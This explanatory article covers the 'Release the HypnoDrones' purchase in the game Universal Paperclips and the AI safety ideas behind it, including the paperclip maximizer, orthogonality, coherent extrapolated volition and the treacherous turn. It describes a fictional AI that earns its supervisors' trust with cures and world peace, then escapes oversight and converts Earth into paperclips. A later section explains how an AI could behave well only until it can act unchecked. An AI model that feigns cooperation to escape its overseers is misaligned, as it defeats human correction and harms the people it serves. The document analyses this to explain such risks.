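# "Release the HypnoDrones" in Universal Paperclips

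## What is Universal Paperclips, and where does the HypnoDrones release come in it?

"Release the HypnoDrones" is a purchase in *Universal Paperclips*, a browser game that the American designer Frank Lantz published in October 2017. The player plays an AI that makes paperclips under human supervision. The AI spends 100 units of its supervisors' trust to release the HypnoDrones, a fleet of flying machines it has built as advertising. After that, nobody supervises the AI, and it goes on to turn the Earth into paperclips.

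The title and plot come from the paperclip maximizer, a thought experiment about a superintelligent AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Lantz built the story as a "clicker", a genre that many players and designers regard as garbage, and he says that reputation was part of the attraction.

### The form and the three stages

Clickers, also known as idle or incremental games, consist of little more than a number that grows. *The Ontology of Incremental Games* (Schmalzer, 2019) uses the designer Alexander King's definition, in which a game has at least one currency or number that rises at a set rate with little or no effort, and the player can spend it to make it rise faster. Spending makes it a game. Each purchase temporarily lowers the number but permanently raises its rate, so a player who keeps reinvesting gets compounding growth. Tyler Glaiel's *Number* (2013) has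 only these elements. *Cookie Clicker*, from the same year, adds some strategy through farms, factories and mines that differ in cost and yield.

Several early examples were jokes. *Progress Quest* (2002) mocked online role-playing games by playing itself while the user watched. Ian Bogost's *Cow Clicker* (2010), a parody of Facebook games such as *FarmVille*, gave players a cow they could click once every six hours. More than 50,000 people played it within months, many of them in earnest. According to *2017*, the essay on Lantz's game in the series 50 Years of Text Games, Lantz immediately thought of ways to make *Cow Clicker* more fun, and Bogost had to explain that fun was not the point.

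Lantz's game opens with a count of paperclips, at zero, and a button marked "Make Paperclip". Each press uses an inch of wire and adds one clip. The player sets the price of the clips, which starts at 25 cents. At that price, twenty sales pay for the first AutoClipper, a $5 machine that makes clips automatically. Schmalzer compares this opening to *Lemonade Stand*, a business simulation from 1979, and a new player has little reason to think the game is anything more than that. At 2,000 clips, a panel of computing resources appears with the message "Trust-Constrained Self-Modification enabled", the first strong hint that the player is a machine.

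Projects now start to appear, which are one-off upgrades that the player buys with money, trust, operations (units of computing work) or other resources. Most projects in the first stage serve the business: faster machines, more wire from each spool, an investment fund, advertising. The advertising gets steadily odder, moving from a slogan and a catchy jingle to Hypno Harmonics, which uses "neuro-resonant frequencies to influence consumer behavior", and then to the HypnoDrones, or "autonomous aerial brand ambassadors". According to the players' wiki on Fandom, building the drones takes 70,000 operations and brings no benefit except to unlock one further project, their release. Releasing them takes 100 trust, the game's measure of how far the supervisors let the AI expand itself, and ends the first stage.

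In the second stage, the player converts Earth into paperclips, and there is no more money or customers. Harvester drones gather matter, wire drones turn it into wire, and factories turn the wire into clips. Solar farms power the drones and factories. The player makes all of this equipment out of paperclips. The game's Earth has about 6 octillion grams of matter (6 × 10²⁷), close to the real Earth's mass. When none is left, the player can use 5 octillion clips, 120,000 operations and 10 million megawatt-seconds of stored power to unlock Space Exploration.

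In the third stage, the AI sends out probes that copy themselves, and the player divides each probe's abilities between functions such as speed, replication and protection from hazards. Some probes undergo value drift, meaning they stop sharing the AI's goal, and these "Drifters" eventually grow numerous enough to fight a war. The ending begins when all the matter in the universe has become paperclips, 30 septendecillion of them (3 × 10⁵⁵). The Drifters then offer the AI exile in a new universe, where the game starts again with a small bonus. A player who refuses takes apart the probes, the factories and finally the AI's own processors and memory to recover the remaining scraps, and makes the last clips by hand with the button from the opening screen.

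The release comes late in the game's sequence of decisions, after a long run of small commercial choices, but before practically all of the growth in paperclips. Fandom lists about fifty projects for the first stage and sixteen for the second. The paperclip total has nine digits near the end of the first stage and fifty-six at the end of the game.

### The paperclip maximizer, in two versions

The best-known source for the thought experiment is *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a short conference paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003). It defines a superintelligence as an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field, including social skills. The paper first uses paperclips to show that a superintelligence need not have human motives. Its sole goal could be "something completely arbitrary, such as to manufacture as many paperclips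 as possible", and it would resist any attempt to change that goal. The paper later uses paperclips to illustrate how a project could fail. A well-meaning team of programmers makes "a big mistake" in designing the goal system, and the resulting superintelligence transforms first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories. In the game, the transformation of the Earth is the second stage and the expansion into space is the third.

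Bostrom also explains why such a machine would not reconsider its goal. An agent judges every option, including changing its own goal, by the goal it has at the time. If it wants X, and coming to want Y would make X less likely, it has no reason to change. Bostrom offers this argument as reassurance, since it implies that a superintelligence with a friendly top goal will not deliberately discard it, but the argument applies equally to one whose top goal is making paperclips. He restricts it to systems with an explicit, clearly identified top goal, and notes that humans, with their competing drives, may not have one.

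Two of the likely inventions listed in the paper resemble technologies in the game: self-reproducing interstellar probes and "fine-grained control of human mood, emotion, and motivation", which fairly describes what a HypnoDrone would need. Lantz may or may not have taken these ideas from the paper.

A stricter definition comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute who has written about the dangers of AI since the early 2000s (and who thinks the game handles the drones about right). For Yudkowsky, in *Paperclip maximizer*, the machine always takes the action that it expects to lead to the most paperclips, where each clip counts for as many seconds as it lasts. If clip 1 lasts t₁ seconds, clip 2 lasts t₂ and so on, the machine maximizes the expected value of

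U = t₁ + t₂ + t₃ + …

over the lifetime of the universe. Nothing else enters the sum. People matter to it only as a help, an obstacle or a supply of atoms. The game keeps a cruder tally, of clips made, and a clip that the AI later builds into a factory still counts.

Yudkowsky has some claim to the idea itself. He mentioned a machine devoted to "an infinite number of paperclips" on a mailing list in March 2003, a few months before Bostrom presented his paper in Baden-Baden. Bostrom must have written the paper before he presented it, so the dates don't establish who had the idea first. In 2023 Yudkowsky offered $200 to anyone who could find an earlier message he remembered writing.

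Yudkowsky meant something different by it from what most readers took from Bostrom. *Squiggle Maximizer*, a reference page on LessWrong, the forum where much of this discussion took place, compares the two readings. In the common one, people tell an AI to make paperclips and it does so to excess. Researchers call this a failure of outer alignment, because the people gave the AI the wrong goal. In Yudkowsky's, the makers give the AI some other goal, and the processes inside it converge on one that looks completely arbitrary from the outside. This is a failure of inner alignment. The "paperclips" are then tiny molecular shapes that happen to satisfy that goal using few resources, hence the newer name "squiggles". Stating the goal more carefully might save Bostrom's programmers, but Yudkowsky's could write down exactly the right goal and still end up with a machine that pursued something else.

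The game follows Bostrom. As Schmalzer describes it, the AI makes paperclips because its programming tells it to, and the player makes them because those are the rules. The supervisors run a paperclip business and get paperclips, so the AI is still pursuing their goal when they lose control of it. Yudkowsky's kind of failure appears in the third stage as value drift, but it happens to the AI rather than the supervisors. The AI builds probes to spread its goal, and some of them develop different goals.

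### The orthogonality thesis

Both versions depend on the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. The weak form claims that such combinations can exist. Yudkowsky's *Orthogonality Thesis* adds a strong form, which claims that an intelligent agent with a given goal involves no difficulty beyond that of working out how to achieve the goal. He asks the reader to imagine an alien that credibly offers a million dollars' worth of new wealth for every paperclip. The silliness of the object would not make it harder for people to work out how to make a great many. He argues that a mind that wanted paperclips for their own sake could therefore do the same reasoning.

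The example illustrates the skill well, but it is weaker on whether such a mind would keep its goal, because the people in it want the money. A forum essay, *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, addresses roughly this question. It grants that intelligence does not imply human morality and that very strange minds are possible. It disputes only that we should expect an intelligence able to reflect on and improve itself to stay bound to some thin goal that emerged in training. If that is correct, a paperclip maximizer is still possible, but we should not expect one. Bostrom's argument about goals is the obvious reply, though it covers only machines with an explicit top goal, and it is not clear that a trained system would have one. Lantz's AI has one by design, and the game's rules give it no other goal.

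Lantz saw a likeness between the thesis and playing games. He told GamesBeat, for *This clicker game lets you take over the world with paper clips* (2017), that a clicker gives direct experience of being "a disembodied intelligence that is ruthlessly pursuing an arbitrary goal". Vice drew a similar parallel with the "Omohundro drives", aims such as self-preservation, self-improvement and efficiency that an AI would probably have whatever its main goal was. Anyone who has tried to play *Civilization* well will recognize them. These parallels are weak evidence for the thesis, since a player has many other goals and can close the tab, but they do show how a clever person can spend an evening trying to increase a number that means nothing to them.

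### How Lantz made it

Lantz directed New York University's Game Center. He had been director of game design at Gamelab, the studio behind *Diner Dash*, and had founded Area/Code, a social-games company he sold in 2011 to Zynga, the maker of *FarmVille*. He began *Universal Paperclips* to teach himself JavaScript, the programming language of web pages, and expected it to take a weekend, but it took nine months.

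His model was *Kittens Game*, a clicker game that starts with a village of cats and grows into a study of how societies work. He told GamesBeat that he wanted "lots of complex overlapping systems, only smaller and more focused". The theme came from the AI safety debate, which he had been following with interest, and in particular from LessWrong, which he visited often and where the paperclip maximizer was a familiar idea.

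He had help with two parts. Bennett Foddy, another game designer, made the display for the battles with the Drifters. Hilary Lantz, a software designer and Frank Lantz's wife, worked out the equations for growth. The code that 50 Years of Text Games reprints gives an idea of what these look like. It sets the speed at which the AI gains creativity, a resource it needs for some projects, from its number of processors p:

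speed = log₁₀(p) × p^1.1 + p − 1

One processor yields no creativity, ten yield about 22, and a hundred yield about 416, so going from ten to a hundred increases creativity nearly twentyfold. This kind of growth encourages the player to keep adding processors.

JavaScript stores whole numbers exactly only up to about nine quadrillion, and the paperclip count passes that limit while the AI is still working on Earth. Beyond that, JavaScript keeps only the leading digits, so totals late in the game end in a long row of zeros. The last few clips have to be counted one at a time, so Lantz wrote extra code that overwrites single characters on the screen.

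Lantz announced the game on 9 October 2017. It was free, used plain text in a default font, and had little or no advertising budget. His summary on Twitter, as quoted in Rhizome's *Bostrom's Basilisk*, was "you play an AI who makes paperclips". Lantz later attributed some of the game's success to timing, because there was just enough public discussion of AI safety. A paid version for phones followed, and the game eventually reached two million players. Adam Rogers reported in WIRED that 450,000 people had played within the first 11 days and that most of them had finished. Releasing the HypnoDrones is the only way to complete the first stage, so well over 200,000 people must have done it in less than two weeks.

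## How does the AI earn the trust that the release costs?

The AI starts with 2 trust and needs 100 to release the HypnoDrones. It earns most of the difference, 57 points, by curing baldness and cancer, ending war and stopping global warming. That is more than twice what it usually gets for making paperclips.

### How trust limits the AI

The message that introduces trust, "Trust-Constrained Self-Modification enabled", describes the arrangement well. Processors determine how fast the AI produces operations, and memory determines how many it can hold, at 1,000 per unit. It begins with one of each, and the player can add another of either only while

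processors + memory < trust

Trust limits how many processors and how much memory the AI can have in total, but adding them doesn't reduce trust. The function that adds a processor, reprinted in 50 Years of Text Games, checks that trust is above zero and subtracts nothing from it. An AI that has reached its limit on processors and memory can therefore still spend 100 trust on the release. Spending trust on a project doesn't remove any processors or memory either. According to the Universal Paperclips Wiki, it only stops the player from adding more until trust again exceeds the combined total of processors and memory.

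Besides the release, only two projects in the first stage use up trust. Beg for More Wire uses 1 trust and appears when the player has no wire and no way to pay for any. In it, the AI admits failure and asks for a bigger budget. Hypno Harmonics, the marketing project that leads to the drones, also uses 1 trust.

Vice attributes the trust to the AI's human supervisors, and the game's projects support this. Whoever grants the trust also approves the wire budget and accepts gifts addressed to "the supervisors". GamesBeat's *This paper clip sim will cause your next existential crisis* attributes it to the market, which is a natural guess while the player is busy selling clips. But the AI also gains a point of trust for buying its biggest rival and another for establishing a monopoly, and its customers would have little reason to welcome either.

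### Clips, poems and cures

Making clips earns 1 trust at each of a series of milestones: 3,000 clips, 5,000, 8,000, 13,000 and so on. Each milestone is the sum of the two before it, as in the Fibonacci sequence (1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 …). If F(n) is the nth number in that sequence, the AI's trust from production, including the starting 2, reaches m when its total output reaches

1,000 × F(m + 1) clips

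Each milestone requires about 1.6 times as many clips as the last. Production earns the AI 10 trust by 89,000 clips, 20 by 11 million and 30 by 1.3 billion. Its factories also speed up, but reaching 100 trust through production alone would take about 570 sextillion clips (5.7 × 10²³), so the AI has to find another way to impress people.

The AI begins with small intellectual feats. A project called Creativity lets it use idle operations to think up new problems and solutions, and creativity accumulates only while its memory is full. Six feats then earn 1 trust each and together require 760 creativity. The one that requires the least is a limerick, which opens "There was an AI made of dust, whose poetry gained it man's trust". The next two lines appear in the second stage and require a million creativity: "If is follows ought, it'll do what they thought". They amount to a joke about the orthogonality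 thesis. The AI would behave as people expected if knowing the facts were enough to give it the right values, but the thesis implies that it isn't.

The other feats are more practical than they look. Lexical Processing, the ability to understand human language, unlocks a new advertising slogan. The Hadwiger Problem, a real geometry problem about cutting a cube into smaller cubes, leads to a design that raises the AutoClippers' performance by 500%. The Tóth Sausage Conjecture, also real, is that the most compact way to pack balls in five or more dimensions is in a straight row, like a sausage. Donkey Space, described as "I think you think I think you think", is about guessing what an opponent will do. It leads to Strategic Modeling, in which the AI runs tournaments between simple strategies and earns yomi, a resource that several later projects require.

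The large amounts of trust come from four public benefits, which the Universal Paperclips Wiki lists with these prices:

| Project | Operations | Yomi | Trust earned |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Male Pattern Baldness | 20,000 | none | 20 |
| Global Warming | 50,000 | 4,500 | 15 |
| World Peace | 30,000 | 15,000 | 12 |
| Cure for Cancer | 25,000 | none | 10 |

A cure for baldness earns twice as much trust as a cure for cancer, and it takes the fewest operations of the four projects. The game is joking about the supervisors, who reward the AI for what pleases them and apparently care more about baldness than about world peace.

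The project descriptions are deadpan. World Peace consists of "Pareto optimal solutions to all global conflicts". In economics, an outcome is Pareto optimal if no one can be made better off without making someone else worse off. An outcome in which one side gets everything can meet that definition, so the description guarantees less than it seems to. Still, people seem to get exactly what the AI offers them, since nothing in the descriptions suggests that the peace is a sham or that the cures fail.

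The same projects also improve the returns on the AI's investments, which by this point can earn money faster than selling clips does.

### Coherent Extrapolated Volition

The AI must complete a project called Coherent Extrapolated Volition before any of the four benefits becomes available. The project requires 500 creativity, 3,000 yomi and 20,000 operations. It earns 1 trust, and the four benefits provide the other 57.

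The name comes from a proposal about what goal people should give a superintelligence, if they knew how to give it one. Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) starts with Fred, who has to choose between two boxes and wants the diamond that is in one of them. He guesses box A, but the diamond is in box B. Someone who hands him box A respects his decision but doesn't give him what he wants. In Yudkowsky's terms, Fred's "volition" is to get box B, because he would choose it if he knew where the diamond was.

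The proposal applies this to all of humanity, and to much harder questions than where a diamond is. The AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were, and had "grown up farther together". It would act where those extrapolated wishes agree. Agreement would depend on how strong and clear the wishes are as well as how many people share them, so a strong, clear preference among 10% of people might outweigh a weak, confused one among 60%. Preventing something should also require less agreement than bringing it about. If people's wishes were too chaotic to extrapolate, a young AI should call a programmer, suspend itself or shut down in a controlled way rather than guess.

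Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later reference page, gives a plainer version. The AI would do what existing humans would want if they knew everything it knew, could think as fast as it could, and understood and controlled themselves better, as far as most of them would then agree. The page recommends the idea only to people who are extremely confident that they can align an AI with a complicated goal. It gives not being turned into paperclips as an example of something nearly everyone might agree on.

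Yudkowsky had used a similar example in 2004, in a passage about Fred, a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of artificial intelligence and may not know what a paperclip is. Yudkowsky writes that Fred would still not want anyone to create an AI that "tiled the solar system with paperclips". Lantz named the project after a proposal that explicitly rules out what the player is about to do.

The proposal would make humanity's extrapolated volition the AI's goal, but the AI in the game already has a goal and buys the project to help achieve it. It then works on cures for baldness and cancer, which suggests that it has worked out what people want and uses the knowledge to win their trust. On this reading, it understands human values without adopting them, as the orthogonality thesis allows. Yudkowsky rated choosing a good goal as only moderately difficult compared with designing a goal system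 that doesn't wipe out humanity by default, which nobody in the game appears to have attempted.

The description of Coherent Extrapolated Volition reads "Human values, machine intelligence, a new era of trust." The description of Release the HypnoDrones repeats only the last phrase, "A new era of trust", and leaves out human values. Releasing the drones also uses up trust instead of earning it.

### One route to 100

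Apart from the gifts, the projects provide 66 trust: 6 from the feats, 1 from Coherent Extrapolated Volition, 57 from the public benefits and 2 from the takeovers. Hypno Harmonics uses up 1 of these points, so the other 35 needed for the release must come from production and gifts.

The gifts become available at 85 trust and 101 million clips. The first, "A Token of Goodwill...", costs $500,000 and earns 1 trust. The player can repeat it until trust reaches 100, but the price doubles each time, so g gifts cost

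$500,000 × (2ᵍ − 1)

in total. The ninth alone costs $128 million, and its description is still "Another small gift to the supervisors".

The wiki's strategy guide works out a route with nine gifts, and its project tables and milestones confirm the sum:

| Source | Trust |
|---|---:|
| Production up to 196 million clips, including the starting 2 | 26 |
| Six intellectual feats | 6 |
| Coherent Extrapolated Volition | 1 |
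| Four public benefits | 57 |
| Two takeovers | 2 |
| Nine gifts, costing $255.5 million | 9 |
| Hypno Harmonics | −1 |
| **Total** | **100** |

A player needs one more point of trust for each time they begged for wire. A tenth gift, for another $256 million, would lower the production target to 121 million clips. With no gifts, the target would be 14.9 billion, so bribery saves a great deal of time but isn't strictly necessary. The public benefits are practically essential, because without them the AI would need an astronomical number of clips just to reach 85 trust, when the gifts become available.

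The AI also uses trust from the public benefits to get the memory it needs to build the drones. Building them takes 70,000 operations, which normally require 70 units of memory. In the guide, the player has 21 units by the time the AI completes Coherent Extrapolated Volition, then adds 12 with the trust from curing baldness, 10 from curing cancer, 12 from world peace and 15 from stopping global warming, for a total of exactly 70. On this route, 49 of the 70 units come from trust that people give the AI in gratitude for its good works.

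The guide estimates that the first stage takes three to five hours at a relaxed pace. An expert can finish it in under an hour.

### From the jingle to the drones

The drones develop out of the AI's marketing projects, by way of a song. Combinatory Harmonics, one of the six feats, has the description "Daisy, Daisy, give me your answer do...", a line from the song that the computer HAL sings in *2001: A Space Odyssey* as an astronaut disconnects it. The feat earns 1 trust and allows the AI to write Catchy Jingle, which takes 45 creativity and 4,500 operations and doubles the effectiveness of marketing.

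Catchy Jingle unlocks Hypno Harmonics, which requires 7,500 operations and uses up 1 trust. The description doesn't explain the loss of trust. The supervisors may dislike the idea of hypnotizing customers, or the loss may just be a requirement of the project. The guide advises players to delay the purchase. At that point the business can sell clips faster than it makes them, so better marketing is of little use, and the lost point would cancel out the trust earned from a production milestone. But players must eventually buy Hypno Harmonics to finish the stage, because it is the only way to get the HypnoDrones.

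The wiki's table shows no increase in demand for paperclips from the drones, although a Lifehacker guide for players says they cause one. A player has good reason to expect a fleet of "brand ambassadors" to make the marketing more effective, because every earlier step in the chain did.

### The memory trap

The release requires 100 trust, but trust also limits the combined number of processors and units of memory the AI can have. Building the drones takes 70 units of memory, which leaves room for only 30 processors at 100 trust. A player who has added more than 30 can reach 100 trust and be stuck with too little memory to build the drones. The mistake is easy to make, since processors speed up both operations and creativity. Lifehacker warned that players would be tempted to keep processors and memory balanced, but an even split of 100 trust gives only 50 units of memory, which hold 50,000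 operations.

A small memory shortfall may not matter, because the AI's quantum computer produces bursts of extra operations that can temporarily exceed the memory limit. According to the wiki's guide, 65 units of memory, or even 60, may be enough with good timing. A larger shortfall takes longer to fix. Gifts stop at 100 trust. Production milestones continue past that, but a player with 40 processors who had followed the nine-gift route would need ten more points of trust to reach 70 memory, and the tenth would arrive at 24 billion clips. Another project, Xavier Re-initialization, lets the player reallocate all processors and memory, but it requires 100,000 creativity, whereas none of the six feats requires more than 250.

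Adam Rogers fell into the trap while writing about the game for Wired. By the time he first spoke to Lantz, he had been making paperclips for hours with no way to advance. Lantz told him that the game's design was at fault and that many other people had got stuck. He suggested using the browser's JavaScript console to add ten units of memory. Rogers asked whether Lantz was telling him to "Kobayashi Maru" the game, a reference to the unwinnable test in *Star Trek* that Captain Kirk passed by reprogramming the simulator. Lantz said yes and emailed him a link. Rogers changed the code, which gave the AI memory that its supervisors had never approved, and he went on to destroy the world in the game.

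## What happens when the drones are released, and why does the player do it?

The player releases the drones by clicking once on a project called "Release the HypnoDrones". It requires 100 trust and appears in the same list as the wire upgrades and the advertising slogan. The game never shows what the drones do to people, so players and critics have had to infer it, and they disagree.

### The change on the screen

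*Universal Paperclips* consists almost entirely of text panels, so the player sees the takeover as a change of panels. The Business panel disappears, along with the AI's funds, unsold inventory, price per clip, public demand and marketing. The AutoClippers and the investment fund also disappear. New panels show matter in grams and power in megawatts.

The release also seems to have its own display. *Machine Learning Simulator*, a game built on top of Lantz's page, still has a block in its code called "hypnoDroneEventDiv", with a slot for text separate from the five-line log where the game's messages normally appear.

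*Universal Paperclips Bot*, a script by metanomial that plays the game automatically, checks a variable called humanFlag before it does anything that belongs to the first stage, such as buying wire, setting the price or paying for advertising. Metanomial has written "Free-will era" beside the check. The script doesn't define humanFlag, so it must take the variable from the game, as it does with trust and wire. Presumably the game switches humanFlag off when the drones are released.

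Paperclip production stops immediately. The AI has lost its clip-making machines along with the rest of the business, and it can't make another clip until it completes Tóth Tubule Enfolding, a technique for building those machines out of paperclips. The name recalls the sausage conjecture that earned the AI a point of trust in the first stage. By the figures in the Universal Paperclips Wiki, this project and the five for the rest of its equipment take 205,000 operations in total, nearly three times what 70 units of memory can hold. The factory project also takes 100 million clips, and on the nine-gift route the AI has made only about 196 million by the time it releases the drones.

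Lantz found this part of the game hard to scale. "The numbers get really weird once you throw humans under the bus," he told Wired. He was trying to work out how many grams of matter the Earth contains and what would happen if each one became a paperclip. At a gram each, all the clips from the first stage would weigh about 200 tonnes. The 6 octillion grams available in the next stage would make about 30 quintillion times as many clips.

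Trust disappears as well, including any beyond the 100, and Swarm Gifts eventually take its place. Once the AI has 200 drones, it can link them into a computing network that produces gifts, which let it add processors and memory. The AI, which gave gifts to its supervisors in the first stage so that it could grow, now receives them from its own machines. The swarm needs a good deal of attention, and the panel has buttons to feed, teach, entertain, clad and synchronize it.

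### What happens to the people

The game gives very little information about the HypnoDrones. Their name and the marketing project behind them suggest hypnosis, but Rhizome is right to call the method "never-revealed".

Accounts of the result vary. Rogers wrote in Wired of "the hypnodrones that destroy the world", while Rhizome describes them as placing the world under "complete AI domination". GamesBeat refers to "the fall of humanity", which could mean destruction or domination. The subheading of Rock Paper Shotgun's *Paperclips is a scary clicker game about an ambitious AI* is "Hi! It looks like you're trying to enslave humanity...", a joke about the talking paperclip in old versions of Microsoft Office. According to TV Tropes, a fan-written catalogue of storytelling devices, the drones leave the AI free to convert all of Earth's matter. In Vice's account, the AI bribes people into letting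 it take over the planet, then turns them into paperclips.

Rhizome's account of the release fits the game better. Harvester drones, not the HypnoDrones, take the Earth apart, and the AI must develop them after the second stage begins. Rogers's phrase fairly summarizes where the release leads, but it skips a stage. The label "Free-will era" also agrees with Rhizome, because it implies that people survive the release and lose control of themselves, though it is only one player's comment.

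We can fairly safely infer that humanity later dies out, though the game doesn't show it. The AI can't leave for space until the count of available matter reaches zero. Humanity weighs roughly 400 million tonnes, less than a ten-trillionth of the Earth, so converting it into wire would make no visible difference to the count. But anyone still alive when the count reached zero would have no planet to live on, and the game has no project for moving people elsewhere.

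Vice's claim of bribery is harder to support, because the gifts are optional and only increase trust. But the AI does have to spend trust to release the drones, which suggests that the supervisors allow it. It is unclear whether they know what the drones will do, since the only description given is the one about brand ambassadors.

Even before the release, people appeared in the game mainly as a percentage of demand, a rate of sales and a trust score. Vice points out that a player can push demand to something like 30,000% without learning what a world that needs so many paperclips looks like, or whether people have started to live in paperclip houses. Schmalzer argues that in an incremental game the system and its "guise", or fictional dressing, merge, and the player takes the role of a computer. The fictional machine increases numbers, and so does the player. Such a machine would have no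 use for a picture of its customers, which may explain why the player doesn't get one.

### Why players press the button

Players release the drones mostly because there is nothing else left to do. They have already spent 70,000 operations building the HypnoDrones, which are useless until released. After hours of upgrades that returned more than they used, the release looks like another upgrade that requires more resources.

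Some players have a fair idea of what they are about to do. The Rhizome essay quotes late-night texts from a friend who was playing the game. One read "I can cure cancer soon", and another read "I'm going to release some drones and then I think it'll all be over."

The script needs no idea at all. Ten times a second it looks for a project it can afford and buys it, so the line of code that buys a better AutoClipper would also release the HypnoDrones. (It might have to wait. It adds about six processors for every ten units of memory, which at 100 trust leaves it some eight units short of the 70 normally needed to build the drones.)

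Lantz thinks that human players are in a similar position. He told Wired that playing a game, especially an addictive one, gives people direct experience of being "fully compelled by an arbitrary goal". He sees this as the orthogonality thesis in practice. Rogers adds that nobody can say why a player should surround the king in chess, or get to the end of Candyland first, except that those are the rules.

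The release is weak evidence for his argument because players have little choice. They can refuse, and Vice mentions that some keep the AI "in its lane", but the game has no ending for them. They can only go on selling paperclips or close the tab. Lantz wrote those rules, so if nearly everyone who gets that far releases the drones, this may reflect the game's design more than the players.

Players also probably don't want what the AI wants. Rogers's paperclip count kept rising during the hours he was stuck, but he was miserable because he wanted to see the next part of the game. An AI that valued only paperclips would have been impatient too, because a planet's worth of matter was still out of reach. The two would behave the same way, but the player is motivated by curiosity about the story, which he brings from outside the game.

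Yet Rogers is also the best example in Lantz's favour, because the game can't have forced him to do what he did when he got stuck. Nobody would have blamed him for giving up, but he pretended to work while he waited for Lantz's email, and then he cheated. "It's like I have been given magic powers," he wrote.

Lantz described a limit to the comparison about two years after the game came out, in *Frank Lantz on the Logic and Emotion of Games*, an interview with the physicist Sean Carroll. He said that players voluntarily submit to a set of rules, then stop, step back and see that the rules could have been different. He had played a troll in the online game *World of Warcraft* and hated the enemy faction, but "it wasn't real hate". By the same reasoning, a player who releases the drones is acting out the end of the world without wanting it. The AI can't step back, because it has no other life,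 outside the game, in which paperclips don't matter.

So the argument holds only while the player is playing. A better example may be one Lantz gave Carroll. He said that serious Go players give up the rest of their lives to explore a single problem for its own sake. They are closer to the AI's situation than someone spending an evening with a clicker game, and they are free to do something else.

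### When the AI has to trust its probes

In the third stage, the AI has to trust its probes, as its supervisors had to trust it, because it can't explore the universe by itself. Each point of trust it gives them raises one of eight abilities. A probe with too few points may be slow and fragile, or unable to copy itself. The AI increases the total with yomi, which it still earns from strategy tournaments. According to the wiki, the supply of yomi is the main limit on growth once the probes are multiplying steadily.

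More trust also means more value drift. The probe panel counts probes "Lost to value drift" separately from those lost to hazards or combat. Once there are a million Drifters, as the disloyal probes are called, the AI can give its own probes the ability to fight. Combat is one of the eight abilities that use up trust, so the AI fights the Drifters by spending trust on its remaining probes. Victories earn honor, which the AI can spend on a higher limit for probe trust. It can also earn 50,000 honor at once by building a Monument to the Driftwar Fallen, which takes 50 nonillion paperclips.

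In the game, a steady percentage of the fleet drifts. Venkat Arun, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, describes how something similar could happen through natural selection. One machine might put slightly more energy into copying itself and slightly less into paperclips, or save material by making smaller ones. Unless a central authority enforced the original goal, the better copiers would eventually dominate. In the game the player is that authority but faces much the same trade-off, since points put into self-replication can't go to building factories.

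A more cautious AI might not send the probes. Gans's *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* uses an economic model to show that a paperclip AI may, under certain designs for self-improvement, hold back from developing more powerful capabilities. Those capabilities would give it the same control problem that humans have with AI, and could take the resources it wants for paperclips. Lantz's AI doesn't have that option, because without probes the game stops at Earth. Holding back would also be a mistake by its own count, because although it loses some of its probes and has to fight a war, it wins and gets the rest of the universe.

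Rogers treats the two rebellions as the same, with the probes doing to the AI what the AI did to its human masters. Vice calls this reversal "a neat inversion". The rebellions are alike, but the human supervisors were much worse off than the AI. They trusted a single machine and lost everything in one purchase, while the AI can watch the number of Drifters rise and has time to arm itself. The causes also differ, since the AI never stopped caring about paperclips as the Drifters did.

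The Drifters seem to notice that the AI is still making paperclips, even though it has had no supervisors since it released the HypnoDrones. When the war is over and the matter has run out, their Emperor sends the AI a message, one line at a time, through the list of projects where the release once appeared. One of the lines is "You Are Obedient and Powerful".

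## How is the scene cited, and how well does it depict an AI escaping its overseers?

The best-known comment on the HypnoDrones comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who received an early version of the game from Lantz and spent some hours playing it. He told Wired that the game gets AI right, citing the drones as an example. The AI builds them but does not release them "before it's ready", and there is no long fight with the humans "because the AI is smarter than that". He said that anyone who had no ethics and was paid to make as many paperclips as possible would do the same, and that this shouldn't even be surprising. Bostrom had looked at the game, his assistant wrote, but wasn't sharing quotes on it.

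Yudkowsky describes the events accurately, but he credits the AI with choosing to wait, when the rules prevent the release until the player has 100 trust. Lantz also chose to leave out a war by giving the humans no way to fight back, so the one-click victory is not evidence that a real AI could win like that. Yudkowsky's verdict amounts to saying that the scene agrees with his own view that a much smarter opponent doesn't start a fight until it is sure of the result.

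### The treacherous turn

Bostrom calls this pattern the treacherous turn in *Superintelligence* (2014), which Lantz had read. A weak AI cooperates with its makers, and cooperates better as it gets smarter. Once it is strong enough to succeed, it strikes without warning and begins to reshape the world to suit its own goal.

Bostrom was arguing against a plan that sounds sensible: keep the AI in a confined setting, watch how it behaves, and let it out when it has behaved well for long enough. An AI with bad aims would behave well in confinement too, because it would see that good behavior was the way out. The point can be put in terms of odds. Each good deed changes the odds that an AI is safe as follows:

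new odds = old odds × P(good deed | safe) ÷ P(good deed | unsafe)

Suppose an AI is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and a safe AI always behaves well. If an unsafe one behaves well only half the time, five independent good deeds raise the odds that the AI is safe to 32 to 1. If an unsafe one also always behaves well, because it is planning ahead, the odds stay even however many good deeds it does.

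Wired, Vice and Rhizome all discuss the game alongside Bostrom's ideas, but none of them applies his term "treacherous turn" to the drones. Much of the concept still fits. As the AI becomes more capable, its good works grow from a limerick to world peace. Vice points out that the projects on climate change and peace matter to the AI only because they earn trust. The only warning of the turn is the name of a project, and afterwards the supervisors have no further say.

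The timing fits less well. Bostrom's AI turns on its makers once it no longer needs their goodwill, whereas Lantz's AI has to use up 100 points of its supervisors' trust to release the drones. That trust reflects what the supervisors will allow, not what they could prevent. The AI is also rather weak when it turns, because it loses its clip-making machines along with the business. If the hypnosis failed, it would have neither income nor its supervisors' goodwill.

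The player's intent is also different. In the usual telling, the AI plans its betrayal while it is being helpful, but a first-time player plans no betrayal. They cure baldness to get more memory, and may not know what the drones do until they have released them. Bostrom's book describes a closer case, in which an AI with the goal of making its sponsor happy does so by being useful until it can put electrodes in the sponsor's brain. It needn't have deceived anyone, since it only found a more effective method. A player who buys the jingle, then Hypno Harmonics, then the drones similarly takes the strongest marketing on offer each time.

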